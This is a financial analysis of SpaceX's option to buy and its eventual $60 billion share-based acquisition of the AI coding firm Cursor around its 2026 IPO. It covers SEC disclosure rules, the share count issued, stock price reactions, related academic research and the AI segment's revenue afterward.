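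The fees changed the point at which buying made sense. With an ordinary option at $60 billion, SpaceX would decline if Cursor were worth $55 billion. But declining here cost $10 billion, so SpaceX would do better to buy and lose $5 billion. The results for different values, in billions of dollars, are:

| Cursor's value to SpaceX | Result of buying | Result of walking away |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | +20 | −10 |
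| 60 | 0 | −10 |
| 50 | −10 | −10 |
| 40 | −20 | −10 |

The break-even value was $50 billion, or somewhat more if SpaceX could have kept useful results from the joint work after declining to buy Cursor. Investors were about to put money into Cursor at a $50 billion valuation, so SpaceX had a financial reason to decline only if Cursor became worth less than those investors thought.

The form of payment also favored buying. SpaceX would buy Cursor with newly issued shares, while walking away after the IPO would cost it $10 billion in cash, and it had $24.7 billion at the end of 2025. The IPO would make the $10 billion much easier to afford, but it would still be a large sum to spend without acquiring anything. Fortune (2026) wrote on June 4 that the acquisition looked "highly likely" because of the cancellation payment.

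### The June merger agreement

SpaceX disclosed a binding agreement to buy Cursor on June 16, the third day of trading and about a week before it could have exercised the option. Cursor must have agreed to the earlier date, since SpaceX had no right yet to force a sale.

According to SpaceX's SEC filing, as reported by The Next Web, a SpaceX subsidiary called X67 Inc. would merge into Cursor, which would survive as a company wholly owned by SpaceX. Buyers often use this structure because the acquired company keeps its legal identity and its contracts usually stay in force. A supplier can still leave, as OpenAI's notice to Cursor in August showed.

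The agreement set the payment at $60 billion in SpaceX shares. To determine the number of shares, SpaceX would divide that amount by its average share price over the seven trading days before closing. At an average of $150, Cursor's owners would receive 400 million shares, and at $120 they would receive 500 million. This protected them if SpaceX's shares fell before the closing, but SpaceX's existing shareholders would then own a smaller part of the company. SpaceX issued about 389 million shares, according to MENA Startup Digest's *SpaceX Completes $60B Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor*.

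In the June 1 version of its prospectus, SpaceX wrote that it had carried out "preliminary due diligence" on Cursor and could not predict whether it would use the option. It announced the binding agreement 15 days later. Given that short gap, the purchase was very probably well advanced while investors were deciding whether to buy shares in the IPO. However, SpaceX may have finished its checks in between, and companies sometimes draft the merger agreement when they negotiate an option.

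### Cursor's funding round and the alternatives

TechCrunch reported Cursor's talks over the $2 billion round on April 17, as Granda noted, and Cursor signed the option agreement two days later. The Decoder reported that Cursor halted the round as part of the deal, which is consistent with the exclusivity terms. Cursor had no reason to revive the round after the June agreement, because SpaceX was buying the whole company.

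Cursor could abandon the round because it already had more cash than the round would have raised, and computing power was harder for it to get than money. The new investors would have received about 4 percent of the company for $2 billion. If SpaceX decided not to buy Cursor, Cursor would receive $10 billion without giving up any shares.

The main alternatives compare as follows:

| | For SpaceX | For Cursor |
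|---|---|---|
| SpaceX agrees to buy in April | It secures Cursor, but takes on the whole purchase before finishing its checks and probably has to publish Cursor's accounts | Its owners get a firm sale, but any payment before the IPO would be in shares they could not easily sell |
| SpaceX takes an option | It fixes the price and gains two months to decide, but owes $10 billion if it declines | It gets computing at once and either $60 billion in shares or $10 billion, but SpaceX chooses which |
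| SpaceX waits until after the IPO | It commits nothing, but risks a higher price or a rival buyer | It raises $2 billion and stays independent, but without SpaceX's larger commitment of computing |

SpaceX also had a reason to prefer paying after the listing, since a higher share price could mean issuing fewer shares. When it bought xAI in February, it gave some staff a choice between SpaceX shares and cash, on terms that valued each SpaceX share at about $105 after adjusting for a later stock split. At that price, $60 billion would have taken about 570 million shares, compared with 444 million at the IPO price of $135. SpaceX could not know the IPO price in April, but the press was already reporting valuations far above February's.

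If SpaceX had agreed in April to buy Cursor, it probably still would not have owned the company before the IPO. The actual purchase closed 59 days after it was announced in June. The same interval from April 19 would have ended on June 17, five days after SpaceX's shares began trading. An April agreement would have had a bigger effect on what SpaceX had to tell investors about the deal.

### Rule 3-05

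A company that is about to acquire a large business can look very different a few months after selling its shares. Rule 3-05 of Regulation S-X, the SEC's rules on financial statements, can therefore require the buyer's prospectus to include the target's audited accounts. The rule covers completed and "probable" acquisitions, but only if the target is large compared with the buyer.

The rule measures size in three ways. The investment test compares the purchase price with the market value of the buyer's shares, or with the buyer's total assets if its shares have no market value. The asset test compares the two companies' total assets. The income test compares their profit and revenue, and for a buyer with regular revenue it uses whichever gives the lower percentage. The buyer may need to provide the target's accounts if any one test gives a high enough result.

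SpaceX had no market value in the rule's sense before its shares traded, so the investment test used its total assets at the end of 2025, which were $92.1 billion:

| Test | Cursor | SpaceX | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $60 billion price | $92.1 billion in assets | 65% |
| Assets | $3.1 billion | $92.1 billion | 3% |
| Income, by revenue | under $2 billion | $18.7 billion | under 11% |

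Cursor's revenue here is an upper limit for its last financial year, based on the annualized figures that Sacra and The Decoder reported.

For a purchase that is still pending when a company sells shares, the threshold is 50 percent. Above that, the prospectus must include two years of the target's audited accounts, plus unaudited accounts for any recent months the rules require. Cursor was at 65 percent. Even the $50 billion valuation from its funding round would have put it at 54 percent, and only a price below about $46 billion would have avoided the requirement.

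The result depends almost entirely on SpaceX being unlisted. The purchase would have come to less than 5 percent of SpaceX's February valuation of $1.25 trillion. Because investors valued SpaceX at many times its assets, the rule treated Cursor as a huge purchase, while SpaceX's owners would have seen it as a fairly small one.

### Whether the purchase was "probable"

SpaceX had to include Cursor's accounts only if the purchase was probable, and the SEC sets no percentage threshold for "probable". Under its staff guidance, a purchase is in effect probable if investors could not make an informed decision from the buyer's accounts alone. Companies and their auditors look at how far negotiations have gone, whether the board has approved the deal, the penalties for backing out and which regulators still have to agree.

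SpaceX could reasonably argue that the purchase was not yet probable. It had no duty to buy, its board had not given final approval, and it was still checking Cursor's business. The strongest counterargument is that the $10 billion made declining a poor choice unless Cursor lost much of its value. The June agreement suggests that this counterargument was right about the likely outcome, although SpaceX's lawyers had to judge the question before then.

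The June 1 prospectus includes SpaceX's accounts but not Cursor's. SpaceX evidently either concluded that it could leave Cursor's out or got permission from the SEC's staff, who can waive the requirement. A signed merger agreement in April would have made the omission much harder to defend. The option gave SpaceX most of the commercial benefit of an agreed purchase without clearly making the purchase probable.

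### What investors could learn about Cursor

Granda predicted that SpaceX would leave out Cursor's details. SpaceX did omit Cursor's results, but it disclosed the deal's price, the exercise period, both fees and how it would value its own shares. Besides Cursor's cash, Garfinkle found Cursor's total assets ($3.1 billion) and liabilities (about $550 million) in the prospectus.

A balance sheet shows what a company owned and owed on a particular day. Investors would have needed an income statement to see how much Cursor sold, what it paid OpenAI and other model makers, and how much it lost. Audited figures could have confirmed or corrected Sacra's estimate of Cursor's gross margin. Without them, investors had good evidence that Cursor had plenty of cash, but almost none about how quickly the company was spending it.

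Garfinkle wrote that the purchase was "not guaranteed" but clearly played "a key role in the story" SpaceX was telling investors. SpaceX could present Cursor as important to its strategy while treating the purchase as too uncertain to require Cursor's financial statements. That was not necessarily improper, because Rule 3-05 depends on the size and likelihood of a purchase, not on how much a company talks about it. But it left investors to judge an important part of the AI plan mainly from press reports.

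### Accounts after the closing

The question of filing Cursor's accounts came up again when the deal closed on August 14. A listed company usually has about 75 days after closing to file the accounts of a business it has bought, if any of the tests gives a result above 20 percent. For Cursor, that deadline would have been October 30.

If the investment test used SpaceX's market value, the result would fall to a few percent and SpaceX would no longer need to file Cursor's accounts. But the rule takes that value from the last five trading days of the month before the companies announced or agreed the purchase. SpaceX and Cursor reached their binding agreement in June, and SpaceX had no traded shares in May. Read literally, the rule would still compare the price with SpaceX's total assets, which would again give 65 percent and require two years of audited accounts. SpaceX may have interpreted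 the rule differently or obtained a waiver, and it is unclear whether it ever filed Cursor's accounts.

This makes it less likely that SpaceX was trying to keep the accounts private permanently. Waiting until July to sign would have given it a stronger case for using its market value, because its shares would have traded during the last five days of June. Signing four days after the listing makes more sense if SpaceX mainly wanted to keep the accounts out of the prospectus, or if it had not planned the timing around this rule.

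### Documented and plausible reasons

The contract shows that SpaceX and Cursor arranged the purchase around the IPO, but SpaceX doesn't explain why in its descriptions of the option. Payment is the reason the contract supports most directly, because the companies agreed to use a market price for SpaceX's shares if the purchase closed after the listing. Otherwise, Cursor's owners would have had to accept SpaceX's own valuation of shares that were difficult to sell.

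SpaceX may have chosen an option to avoid delaying its IPO, but this motive, though plausible, is undocumented. It published its prospectus 31 days after signing the option, which would have been very little time to prepare two years of Cursor's accounts to the SEC's standards. A delay could also have been expensive, because SpaceX spent $10.1 billion on equipment and buildings in the first quarter of 2026 and the IPO was going to raise $75 billion.

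However, under the SEC's limits on the age of accounts, SpaceX could have listed as late as about August 12, two months after it did, and still used its first-quarter figures. Cursor may also have had audited accounts already, since large investors often ask for them. Neither Granda nor Garfinkle cited anyone at either company who said that the purpose was to limit disclosure. The claim that SpaceX postponed the purchase to protect its IPO timetable is therefore an inference from the rules and the dates.

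The explanation that SpaceX needed more time to examine Cursor has better evidence, because SpaceX told investors that it expected to continue its checks before deciding. Needing time explains why it wanted an option, but not why the exercise period depended on the IPO, since a fixed date in June or July would have given it just as much time.

SpaceX would have had much less reason to delay the purchase until its shares were trading if it had not been planning an IPO. The IPO is a weaker explanation for the deal's date, which Cursor's funding round could account for.

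## Share prices, valuation and research on acquisitions around IPOs

The prospect of owning Cursor might have led investors to pay more for SpaceX shares in the IPO. Because SpaceX agreed to pay for Cursor in shares at their market price, a higher share price would have let it buy Cursor with fewer shares. By rough estimates, both effects were much smaller than the headlines of June 2026 suggested.

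### Revenue multiples

At the IPO price of $135, SpaceX was worth about $1.78 trillion, or about 95 times its 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. This valuation uses the late-July count of 13.18 billion shares that Nordqvist (2026) reports in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*. The $60 billion price for Cursor was 30 times its annualized revenue using PitchBook's figure of $2 billion, 20 times using the $3 billion it probably had in April, and 15 times using the $4 billion it had reached by June.

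On these numbers SpaceX seems to have found a bargain. If investors pay $95 for each dollar of SpaceX's revenue, and SpaceX can buy Cursor's revenue at $20 a dollar, every dollar it buys should be worth $75 more inside SpaceX than outside. Finance textbooks call this the bootstrap game. With $3 billion of revenue from Cursor, it works as follows:

| | Revenue | Multiple | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
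| SpaceX alone | $18.7 billion | 95 | $1,780 billion |
| Cursor alone | $3 billion | 20 | $60 billion |
| Combined, if investors apply SpaceX's multiple to everything | $21.7 billion | 95 | about $2,065 billion |
| Combined, if investors value each business separately | $21.7 billion | 85 | $1,840 billion |

In the third row, the purchase makes the combined company worth $225 billion more than SpaceX and Cursor were worth separately. After SpaceX issues 444 million shares to pay for Cursor, each share is worth about $151 instead of $135. In the last row, the combined company is worth the same as its two parts were before, and the share price stays at $135. The average multiple falls from 95 to 85 because Cursor has a lower multiple than SpaceX.

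The last row is closer to how analysts valued SpaceX. Investors paid a high multiple because they expected Starlink, Starship and perhaps data centers in orbit to earn far more, and those prospects don't make a coding subscription more valuable. In April, Granda had valued the rocket and satellite operations separately from the AI business. Morningstar's *SpaceX*, a stock note on the purchase, called it "more or less value-neutral" and cut the estimated fair value of a SpaceX share from $63 to $62. Morningstar raised its best-case estimate from $154 to $169 a share, which implies that Cursor could add more than $200 billion to SpaceX's value if everything went well. It based that increase on higher AI revenue, which SpaceX would still have to earn.

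The gap between the two multiples also depends on how revenue is measured. SpaceX's multiple of 95 uses a full past year, while Cursor's multiple of 20 uses one recent month scaled up to a year. Cursor's annualized revenue reached $1.2 billion only at the end of 2025, so it probably took in around $500 million that year. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* reports that SpaceX's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 was $7.81 billion, or $31 billion at an annual pace.

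| Revenue used | SpaceX at $135 a share | Cursor at $60 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 95 | about 120 |
| Annualized, spring 2026 | 57 | 15 to 20 |

Cursor was the more expensive company based on 2025 revenue but much cheaper based on annualized revenue. However, nobody outside SpaceX knew Cursor's second-quarter figures when the shares went on sale. Because Cursor was growing so fast, the choice of period affects the calculation more than anything else. Neither measure accounts for Cursor's probable loss on serving its customers.

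Anthropic is a fairer comparison because it sold a competing product and also reported annualized revenue. Investors valued it at $380 billion in February, 27 times its annualized revenue at the time. Cursor's multiple of 20 looks reasonable next to that, because Cursor had to buy much of what it sold from companies like Anthropic.

### How much Cursor could have added to the IPO price

If investors in June had thought Cursor was worth $100 billion, SpaceX's right to buy it for $60 billion would have been worth at most $40 billion. That is about $3 a share, or 2 percent of the IPO price. SpaceX sold 555,555,555 shares, so an extra $3 a share would have raised about $1.7 billion.

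The IPO alone would have covered the $10 billion cost of declining to buy Cursor only if the deal had raised the share price by $18, from $117 to the $135 investors paid. Making the deal only to improve the listing would have been a poor bet.

Cursor could have had a larger effect only if it changed how investors saw the rest of the AI business. If it raised the $500 billion premium that Granda saw in SpaceX's AI story by a tenth, it added $50 billion, or nearly $4 a share. TechCrunch and The Next Web had this version of the IPO argument in mind. It could be right, but no one can observe what investors would have paid without the deal.

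The IPO price is little help in judging how the Cursor deal affected SpaceX's valuation. Companies usually offer shares within a price range and adjust the price as orders come in, which gives some idea of demand. SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026), dated June 3, instead gives a single expected price of $135, and SpaceX kept to it. That price put the company above its February valuation of $1.25 trillion but below the $2 trillion rumored in April. A lot besides Cursor changed over those months, including the lease to Anthropic.

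### What $60 billion cost in shares

The idea that the Cursor deal in theory cost Musk "almost nothing" comes from a Fortune article published on the day of the merger agreement, *SpaceX' surging stock paid for the $60 billion Cursor acquisition* (Lazarus, 2026). Lazarus pointed out that SpaceX's market value had risen by about $740 billion since the IPO and that Cursor's price was less than a tenth of that.

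The arithmetic is correct and slightly conservative. With 13.18 billion shares, SpaceX gains $60 billion in market value, the price of Cursor, whenever its share price rises by $4.55. The first trade was at $150, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026). SpaceX's market value had therefore risen by three times Cursor's price before anyone could buy the stock on the exchange.

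But SpaceX's shareholders would have had that gain whether or not SpaceX bought Cursor. If someone's house rises in value by $740,000 and they then spend $60,000 on a car, they have still spent $60,000. SpaceX also could have sold the same new shares to investors for cash, so giving them to Cursor's owners had a real cost. SpaceX's shares fell by $17.06 on August 5, according to Fund Library's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026), a loss of about $225 billion in market value. That is almost four times Cursor's price, but it would be wrong to count the loss as part of the deal's cost, and it is equally wrong to subtract the earlier gain from it.

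The rise in the stock could have made Cursor cheaper in a more limited way, by reducing the number of shares SpaceX had to issue. SpaceX's filing used the IPO price as an example and arrived at about 444.4 million shares, as INDmoney, an investor site, reports. At Monday's closing price of $192.46, Lazarus calculated, it would need only about 312 million. Cursor's owners would then receive about one percentage point less of the company:

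| Price used | SpaceX share price | Shares for $60 billion | Part of the enlarged company |
|---|---|---|---|
| February purchase of xAI | about $105 | 571 million | 4.2% |
| IPO | $135 | 444 million | 3.3% |
| June 15 close | $192.46 | 312 million | 2.3% |
| June 16 peak | $225.64 | 266 million | 2.0% |
| August 5 close | $108.27 | 554 million | 4.0% |
| Completed purchase, including staff awards | about $129 | 464.5 million | 3.4% |

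The number of shares in the deal depended on SpaceX's average share price over the seven trading days before closing. The stock had fallen by August, so SpaceX did not get the June price.

The share count usually reported for the closing implies a stock price that can't be right, because SpaceX was trading well below it that week. The count is 389,289,254 shares, or 2.9 percent of the enlarged company. Dividing $60 billion by it gives about $154 a share, well above the IPO price. The stock closed at $108.27 on August 5, the first day of the pricing period. Two days later it was still only approaching its IPO price, according to International Business Times' *SpaceX Stock Surges After Share Unlock Puts Investors to the Test* (2026). On August 12 it reached $139.99, its highest since July, according to Trading Economics' *SpaceX Stock Price Hits 4-week High* (2026).

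Nordqvist's account of the closing filing explains the difference. The $60 billion also covered shares and options promised to Cursor's staff, while the 389 million shares went only to people who already owned Cursor stock. SpaceX allotted another 1.75 million shares for vested staff awards, which employees had already earned. It also replaced Cursor's unvested awards and its options with about 29.1 million SpaceX stock units and 44.4 million options. Together with the 389 million shares, these come to about 464.5 million shares, or $129 each. The true average may have been somewhat higher, because employees have to pay to use an option, which makes it worth less than a full share. Leaving out the options would give $143, which is above the highest price reported for the period.

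By the time SpaceX paid for Cursor, the surge in its stock had not saved it any shares. It committed about 20 million more shares than it would have needed at the IPO price, and about 107 million fewer than at February's price. But the contract would not have used February's valuation if SpaceX had bought Cursor later while still a private company.

Later filings confirm the size of the share issue. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 13.58 billion shares as of October 15, about 400 million more than in July. The shares issued for Cursor account for nearly all of the increase.

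SpaceX gained more from the fixed price than from its own stock. Cursor's annualized revenue grew from about $3 billion to $4 billion between April and June while the price stayed at $60 billion. At April's multiple of 20 times revenue, Cursor would have cost $80 billion in June.

### The share price around June 16

SpaceX's shares rose on June 16, when it announced the binding agreement to buy Cursor, according to most reports that day. Barchart's *SpaceX to acquire AI coding startup Cursor in $60 billion deal* reported a gain of about 5 percent before the market opened, and INDmoney reported 8 percent. Later in the day the shares were at $215.39, up 11.9 percent from Monday's close, according to Marketlog's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Class A Common Stock*. Their peak of $225.64 that day was still the record in early August.

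However, the financial site Parameter reports that SpaceX's shares had already climbed more than 10 percent in early trading before the Cursor announcement. Afterward they were at $203.40, up only 5.64 percent from Monday's close. The stock therefore fell by about 4 percent from its level just before the announcement, even though the gain since Monday seems to suggest that investors welcomed the deal.

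The size of the increase is another reason to doubt that the Cursor deal caused it. A gain of $22.89 a share added about $300 billion to SpaceX's value. For the deal to explain all of it, investors would have had to believe Cursor was worth $360 billion, six times what SpaceX was paying. Even if SpaceX had got Cursor for free and investors had valued it at $60 billion, the shares should have risen by only about 2.4 percent.

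Financial economists usually handle this problem with an event study. They use several months of past prices to estimate how a stock normally moves with the market, calculate its normal return for the day of the news, and treat the rest of the actual return as the effect of the news. SpaceX had traded for two days, too little history to estimate a normal return, and the stock was moving sharply for other reasons. Only about 4 percent of its shares were available to trade, according to FXStreet's *SpaceX slumps 10% in largest sell-off to date* (2026), so a modest number of buyers or sellers could move the price of the whole company. On June 22 the shares fell 10 percent, which FXStreet attributed to general nervousness about technology stocks and the large number of shares that insiders would soon be free to sell.

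Investors also already expected the purchase from the prospectus and press coverage, so the only news on June 16 was that SpaceX had acted about a week early. Much of their opinion of the purchase itself should have been in the share price from the first trade.

April 21 would have been the right day to study, because the deal surprised most people then, but SpaceX had no public share price. The closing in August is also a poor day to study, because two other events could also have affected the price. SpaceX had just published its first quarterly results, which sent the stock down about 14 percent over spending on AI, and insiders had become free to sell 911.5 million shares, as Patra and Kapadia (2026) report in *SpaceX postQ*. Although that was more than twice the number of shares that went to Cursor's owners, the stock recovered.

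### Paying with highly valued stock

Granda described the purchase in June as a "playbook" in which SpaceX could use its expensive shares to buy companies without spending cash. He told Lazarus that "the higher the stock runs, the cheaper the deal feels". *Stock Market Driven Acquisitions* (2003), by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, sets out a well-known theory of when such a deal really is cheaper. The paper presents a mathematical model and does not study a sample of companies. The model assumes that investors sometimes misprice shares and that managers know when this has happened.

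For example, a company might have 100 shares that trade at $2 each, while its business is worth only $1 a share, or $100 in all. It buys another company worth $50 and pays with 25 new shares, which the market values at $50. The combined business is worth $150, or $1.20 for each of the 125 shares. When investors notice their mistake, the price falls to $1.20. Without the purchase, it would have fallen to $1. The extra 20 cents a share comes from the other company's owners, who gave up a $50 business for shares worth $30.

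In the model, an acquirer's stock can do badly after a purchase that helped its shareholders. Shleifer and Vishny argue that the people running the target may accept overpriced stock because they care more about the near future, either because they plan to sell their shares soon or because the buyer rewards them. *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Cursor's four founders each held 4.5 percent of the company. Each therefore stood to receive SpaceX stock worth about $2.7 billion. They could have considered SpaceX overpriced and still preferred its stock to the risks of competing with Anthropic and OpenAI.

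Whether SpaceX fits the theory depends on what its shares were worth, and analysts' estimates differed almost fivefold. At Morningstar's estimate of $62 a share, the 464.5 million shares that SpaceX committed were worth about $29 billion, so SpaceX got Cursor for half the official price. Morningstar still called the deal neutral, which suggests that it thought Cursor was worth no more than about $29 billion to SpaceX. Axios reported that Wall Street's average target price in August was $293. At that price the same shares would be worth $136 billion, and SpaceX would have done far better to pay cash.

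The contract fits the theory only partly. A company that was sure its stock was overpriced in June would have wanted to fix the number of shares then, at 312 million. SpaceX instead fixed the shares' dollar value at closing, which protected Cursor's owners against a fall in the price until August, but not afterward. SpaceX also agreed in April to pay in shares, before there was a market price to exploit. It could have guessed that the IPO would go well, but Musk and his executives may have believed that the stock was worth what people paid for it.

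SpaceX also had ordinary reasons to pay with shares. It was spending heavily on data centers and could keep its cash for them. Stock can also make sellers share the risk that their company turns out to be worth less than the buyer thought, but this matters little here because Cursor's sellers ended up with only 3.4 percent of SpaceX. If Cursor proved to be worth $10 billion less than SpaceX thought, they would bear $340 million of the loss.

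### Companies that list and then buy

Companies often start buying others soon after going public. In *Going Public to Acquire?* (2010), Ugur Celikyurt, Merih Sevilir and Anil Shivdasani examined US companies that listed between 1985 and 2004. They found that newly listed companies made acquisitions faster than established companies in the same industries, and that acquisitions contributed as much to their growth as research or capital spending. The IPO helped them buy companies by raising cash and creating shares that they could use as payment or sell later to finance more purchases.

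Armen Hovakimian and Irena Hutton reached a similar conclusion in *Merger-Motivated IPOs* (2010). About a third of the newly listed companies they studied made an acquisition within three years. A listing gives a company money and shares to use for acquisitions, and they emphasized that it also reduces uncertainty about what the company is worth. This matters to the owners of a private target who accept the buyer's stock, because they would otherwise have to rely on the buyer's own estimate of its value.

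SpaceX resembles these companies in its speed and use of shares. But its stock went from $192 to $108 in about seven weeks, so the listing settled much less about SpaceX's value than the theory would suggest. And none of the $86.2 billion that the IPO eventually raised went toward buying Cursor.

The stronger claim, that SpaceX listed in order to make acquisitions, is hard to believe. SpaceX paid $250 billion in stock for xAI in February, while it was still private, so it could already make large purchases with its shares. Any reluctance among Cursor's outside investors to take unlisted stock could explain why SpaceX waited to buy Cursor, but not why it listed. SpaceX also needed money for data centers and rockets, and the IPO raised more cash than Cursor's entire price.

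In *The Desire to Acquire and IPO Long-Run Underperformance* (2012), James Brau, Robert Couch and Ninon Sutton studied 3,547 US IPOs from 1985 to 2003. They separated companies that made an acquisition within a year of listing from those that did not, and measured returns from the end of that year so that the acquisitions came first. Over the next three years, the acquirers' shares did 15.6 percent worse on average than those of comparable listed companies, while the non-acquirers' shares did 5.9 percent better.

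The acquisitions may not have caused the gap of more than 20 percentage points. Shleifer and Vishny's theory predicts the same pattern because companies with overpriced shares are the most tempted to pay for acquisitions with them, and those shares would have fallen anyway. A young company can also do badly after an acquisition because its managers are still learning to run a listed business and must also integrate another.

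SpaceX is far outside the range of companies these studies describe. Most of those companies raised tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, against SpaceX's tens of billions, and the samples end more than twenty years before SpaceX listed. SpaceX was also 24 years old when it listed and had absorbed xAI only months earlier. It paid about 3 percent of its shares for Cursor, so even a complete failure would directly reduce its share price only slightly, whereas one bad purchase can ruin a small company. The average results are a reason for caution about companies that make acquisitions soon after listing, but they are a poor basis for predicting SpaceX's returns.

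It is also too early to add SpaceX to the record, because measurement by the method Brau and his colleagues used would not begin until June 2027. In November its shares were at $139.77, according to Digrin's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SPCX)* (2026). That was 3.5 percent above the IPO price and 27 percent below their close on the day before the merger agreement.

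## What happened to revenue and products after the listing

SpaceX's AI segment had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nine times as much as in the last quarter before the Cursor deal. SpaceX published the accounts in October in its quarterly report to the SEC (Form 10-Q) and renamed the segment "Super Intelligence". Most of the increase came from renting computers to other AI companies. Cursor, which SpaceX owned for less than seven weeks of the quarter, probably brought in about 7 percent of the segment's revenue.

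### Two quarters of results

The segment's figures for 2026, in billions of dollars, are:

| | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.82 | 2.56 | 7.56 |
| Part from new cloud services agreements | none | 1.6 | about 5.9 (estimate) |
| Operating result | −2.47 | −1.26 | +0.4 to +1.0 (estimate) |
| Capital spending | 7.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 |

New chip leases supplied 62 percent of SpaceX's AI revenue in the second quarter and almost 90 percent of its growth over the previous year. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* overstated the share when it reported that the quarter's AI revenue came "almost entirely" from renting out chips. The second-quarter figures come from SiliconANGLE (2026) and SpaceX's (2026) transcript of its August 4 earnings call.

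They also explain why the segment's loss halved between the first and second quarters. SpaceX has to pay for a data center whether or not anyone rents it. If the leased chips had stood idle, SpaceX would have saved a little on electricity, but the segment's second-quarter loss would still have been close to $2.9 billion, somewhat larger than the first quarter's. The smaller loss is therefore little evidence that Grok had become a better business.

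The best breakdown of the third quarter, EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026), gives the segment's revenue and capital spending but no operating result. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) puts the whole company's operating profit at $2.79 billion, its first since the listing. The Connectivity segment, which includes Starlink, made $2.37 billion of that, leaving about $0.4 billion in combined operating profit for AI and rockets.

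By the same method, the rocket business lost roughly $0.6 billion in the second quarter. The AI segment made about $1 billion in the third quarter if the rocket business lost that much again, or $0.4 billion if it broke even. Either way, the AI segment had probably stopped losing money eight months after SpaceX bought xAI, well before the 2029 date Granda had cited for xAI's first profit. That forecast was made before the large leases, so xAI's own products could still be far from profitable.

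Granda's other expectation, that SpaceX would have to keep spending more on AI, has held up much better. The segment's capital spending over the first nine months was $40 billion, three times the total for 2025. The Information calculated that SpaceX as a whole burned $16 billion of cash in the second quarter, twice its revenue. In August, chief financial officer Bret Johnsen told analysts to expect similar capital spending in each of the next two quarters. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that by October 20 he was telling them it would roughly double in the fourth quarter, to between $35 billion and $40 billion.

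Johnsen defends this spending by saying that new computing capacity pays for itself in less than a year. At that speed, he said, a chip is almost like the cost of goods sold, meaning something a company buys and resells within the same accounting year. His claim covers only new equipment that SpaceX already has in operation, and a good part of the $40 billion went into data centers that were not yet running. The claim also depends on rents staying high after the first year.

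### Dividing up the third quarter

SpaceX split the segment's third-quarter revenue into $538 million of advertising on X and $7.02 billion of "solutions and infrastructure", which combines leases, Cursor, subscriptions to Grok and X, and data licensing. SpaceX attributed the segment's growth mainly to new cloud services agreements, the purchase of Cursor and greater adoption of Grok, but neither EconoTimes nor Gerut reports a separate amount for any of them.

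Cursor's part has to be estimated. Sacra's *Cursor Makes AI Surpass Starlink and Launch* puts its annualized revenue at about $4 billion in May. SpaceX owned Cursor for 48 days of the quarter, counting August 14. At that annual rate, Cursor's revenue for those days would be about $0.53 billion.

Revenue from subscriptions and data licensing is harder to estimate. The segment's revenue excluding leases was about $0.96 billion in the second quarter, 17 percent more than in the first. If it grew by another 17 percent in the third quarter, it reached about $1.13 billion. Subtracting the known advertising revenue leaves about $0.59 billion for subscriptions and data licensing. The segment's revenue beyond the $1.13 billion would then be rent.

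| Source | Revenue, $ billion | Share of segment | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leased computing | 5.9 | 78% | remainder |
| Subscriptions, data licensing and other | 0.59 | 8% | estimate |
| Advertising | 0.54 | 7% | reported |
| Cursor | 0.53 | 7% | estimate |

The estimates would have to be very wrong to change the ranking of revenue sources. Even if Cursor and the subscriptions had each brought in twice the amounts estimated in the table, leases would still have supplied 63 percent of the revenue.

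On these figures, the segment earned $5 billion more than in the second quarter. About $4.3 billion of that increase came from leases and about $0.5 billion from Cursor. According to Gerut, analysts had expected revenue of $6.47 billion. SpaceX beat that forecast by about twice Cursor's entire estimated contribution. The shares rose more than 8 percent in late trading, according to *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026), but Cursor can't have been the main reason for that either.

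Most of that $0.53 billion moved onto SpaceX's books with Cursor, so a better test is whether Cursor brought Grok new business customers. If Cursor's sales force had already raised Grok's business sales by $200 million a year, more than half of what Grok might have earned from all customers in 2025, the increase over 48 days would be $26 million. That is a third of 1 percent of the segment's revenue, too little to detect in these accounts.

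Grok was growing before Cursor joined. SpaceX's figures imply that subscriptions, data licensing and smaller sources brought in roughly $100 million more in the second quarter than in the first, though the estimate is imprecise because SpaceX rounds its lease revenue to the nearest $100 million. Johnsen credited subscriptions to Grok and X for the increase. This suggests that Grok's subscription business was doing better by summer than commentators assumed in April, but SpaceX did not say how many of the new subscribers were businesses.

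The purchase probably lowered the segment's profit a little, though the leases were earning enough to mask the effect. If Cursor's gross margin was still at Sacra's estimate of about minus 20 percent, Cursor lost around $100 million on its sales in the 48 days. SpaceX also has to count the stock it promised Cursor's staff as a cost while they earn it. The 29.1 million stock units that replaced their unvested awards were worth about $3.8 billion at $129 each. Assuming that cost is spread evenly over four years, it would add another $120 million for the same 48 days.

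### Rent from Anthropic and Google

Sacra puts the contracted computing revenue from Anthropic and Google at about $26 billion a year. Anthropic accounts for $15 billion of that ($1.25 billion a month), which leaves about $11 billion, or roughly $920 million a month, from Google. ICTbusiness names a third customer, the startup Reflection AI.

At the full rate, Anthropic and Google together would pay $6.5 billion a quarter, more than the estimated $5.9 billion for all leases in the third quarter. Timing could explain the gap, since Johnsen told investors in August that some of the capacity for the two companies would start to ramp up later in the third quarter or in October. By then SpaceX had sold another $6.7 billion of computing for the six months from October. That adds more than $1.1 billion a month, over three times what Cursor was earning.

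The leases may be less secure than their size suggests. SpaceX reported $14.1 billion in contracted sales from all the cloud services agreements it signed in the second quarter. But Anthropic's lease alone would bring in more than $50 billion if it ran at the full rate through 2029. That also exceeds the $47.5 billion backlog that Johnsen reported for the whole company, including rockets and Starlink. SpaceX probably counts only the payments a customer cannot cancel, in which case Anthropic could leave long before 2029.

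Rents could also fall. When an analyst asked how long SpaceX could keep charging premium prices, Musk answered that demand for AI computing was growing by 200 percent a year or more, while output of memory chips, the current bottleneck, was growing by about 20 percent. He has an obvious interest in this forecast, but it was consistent with Anthropic's complaint in its accounts about the high cost of short-term computing contracts.

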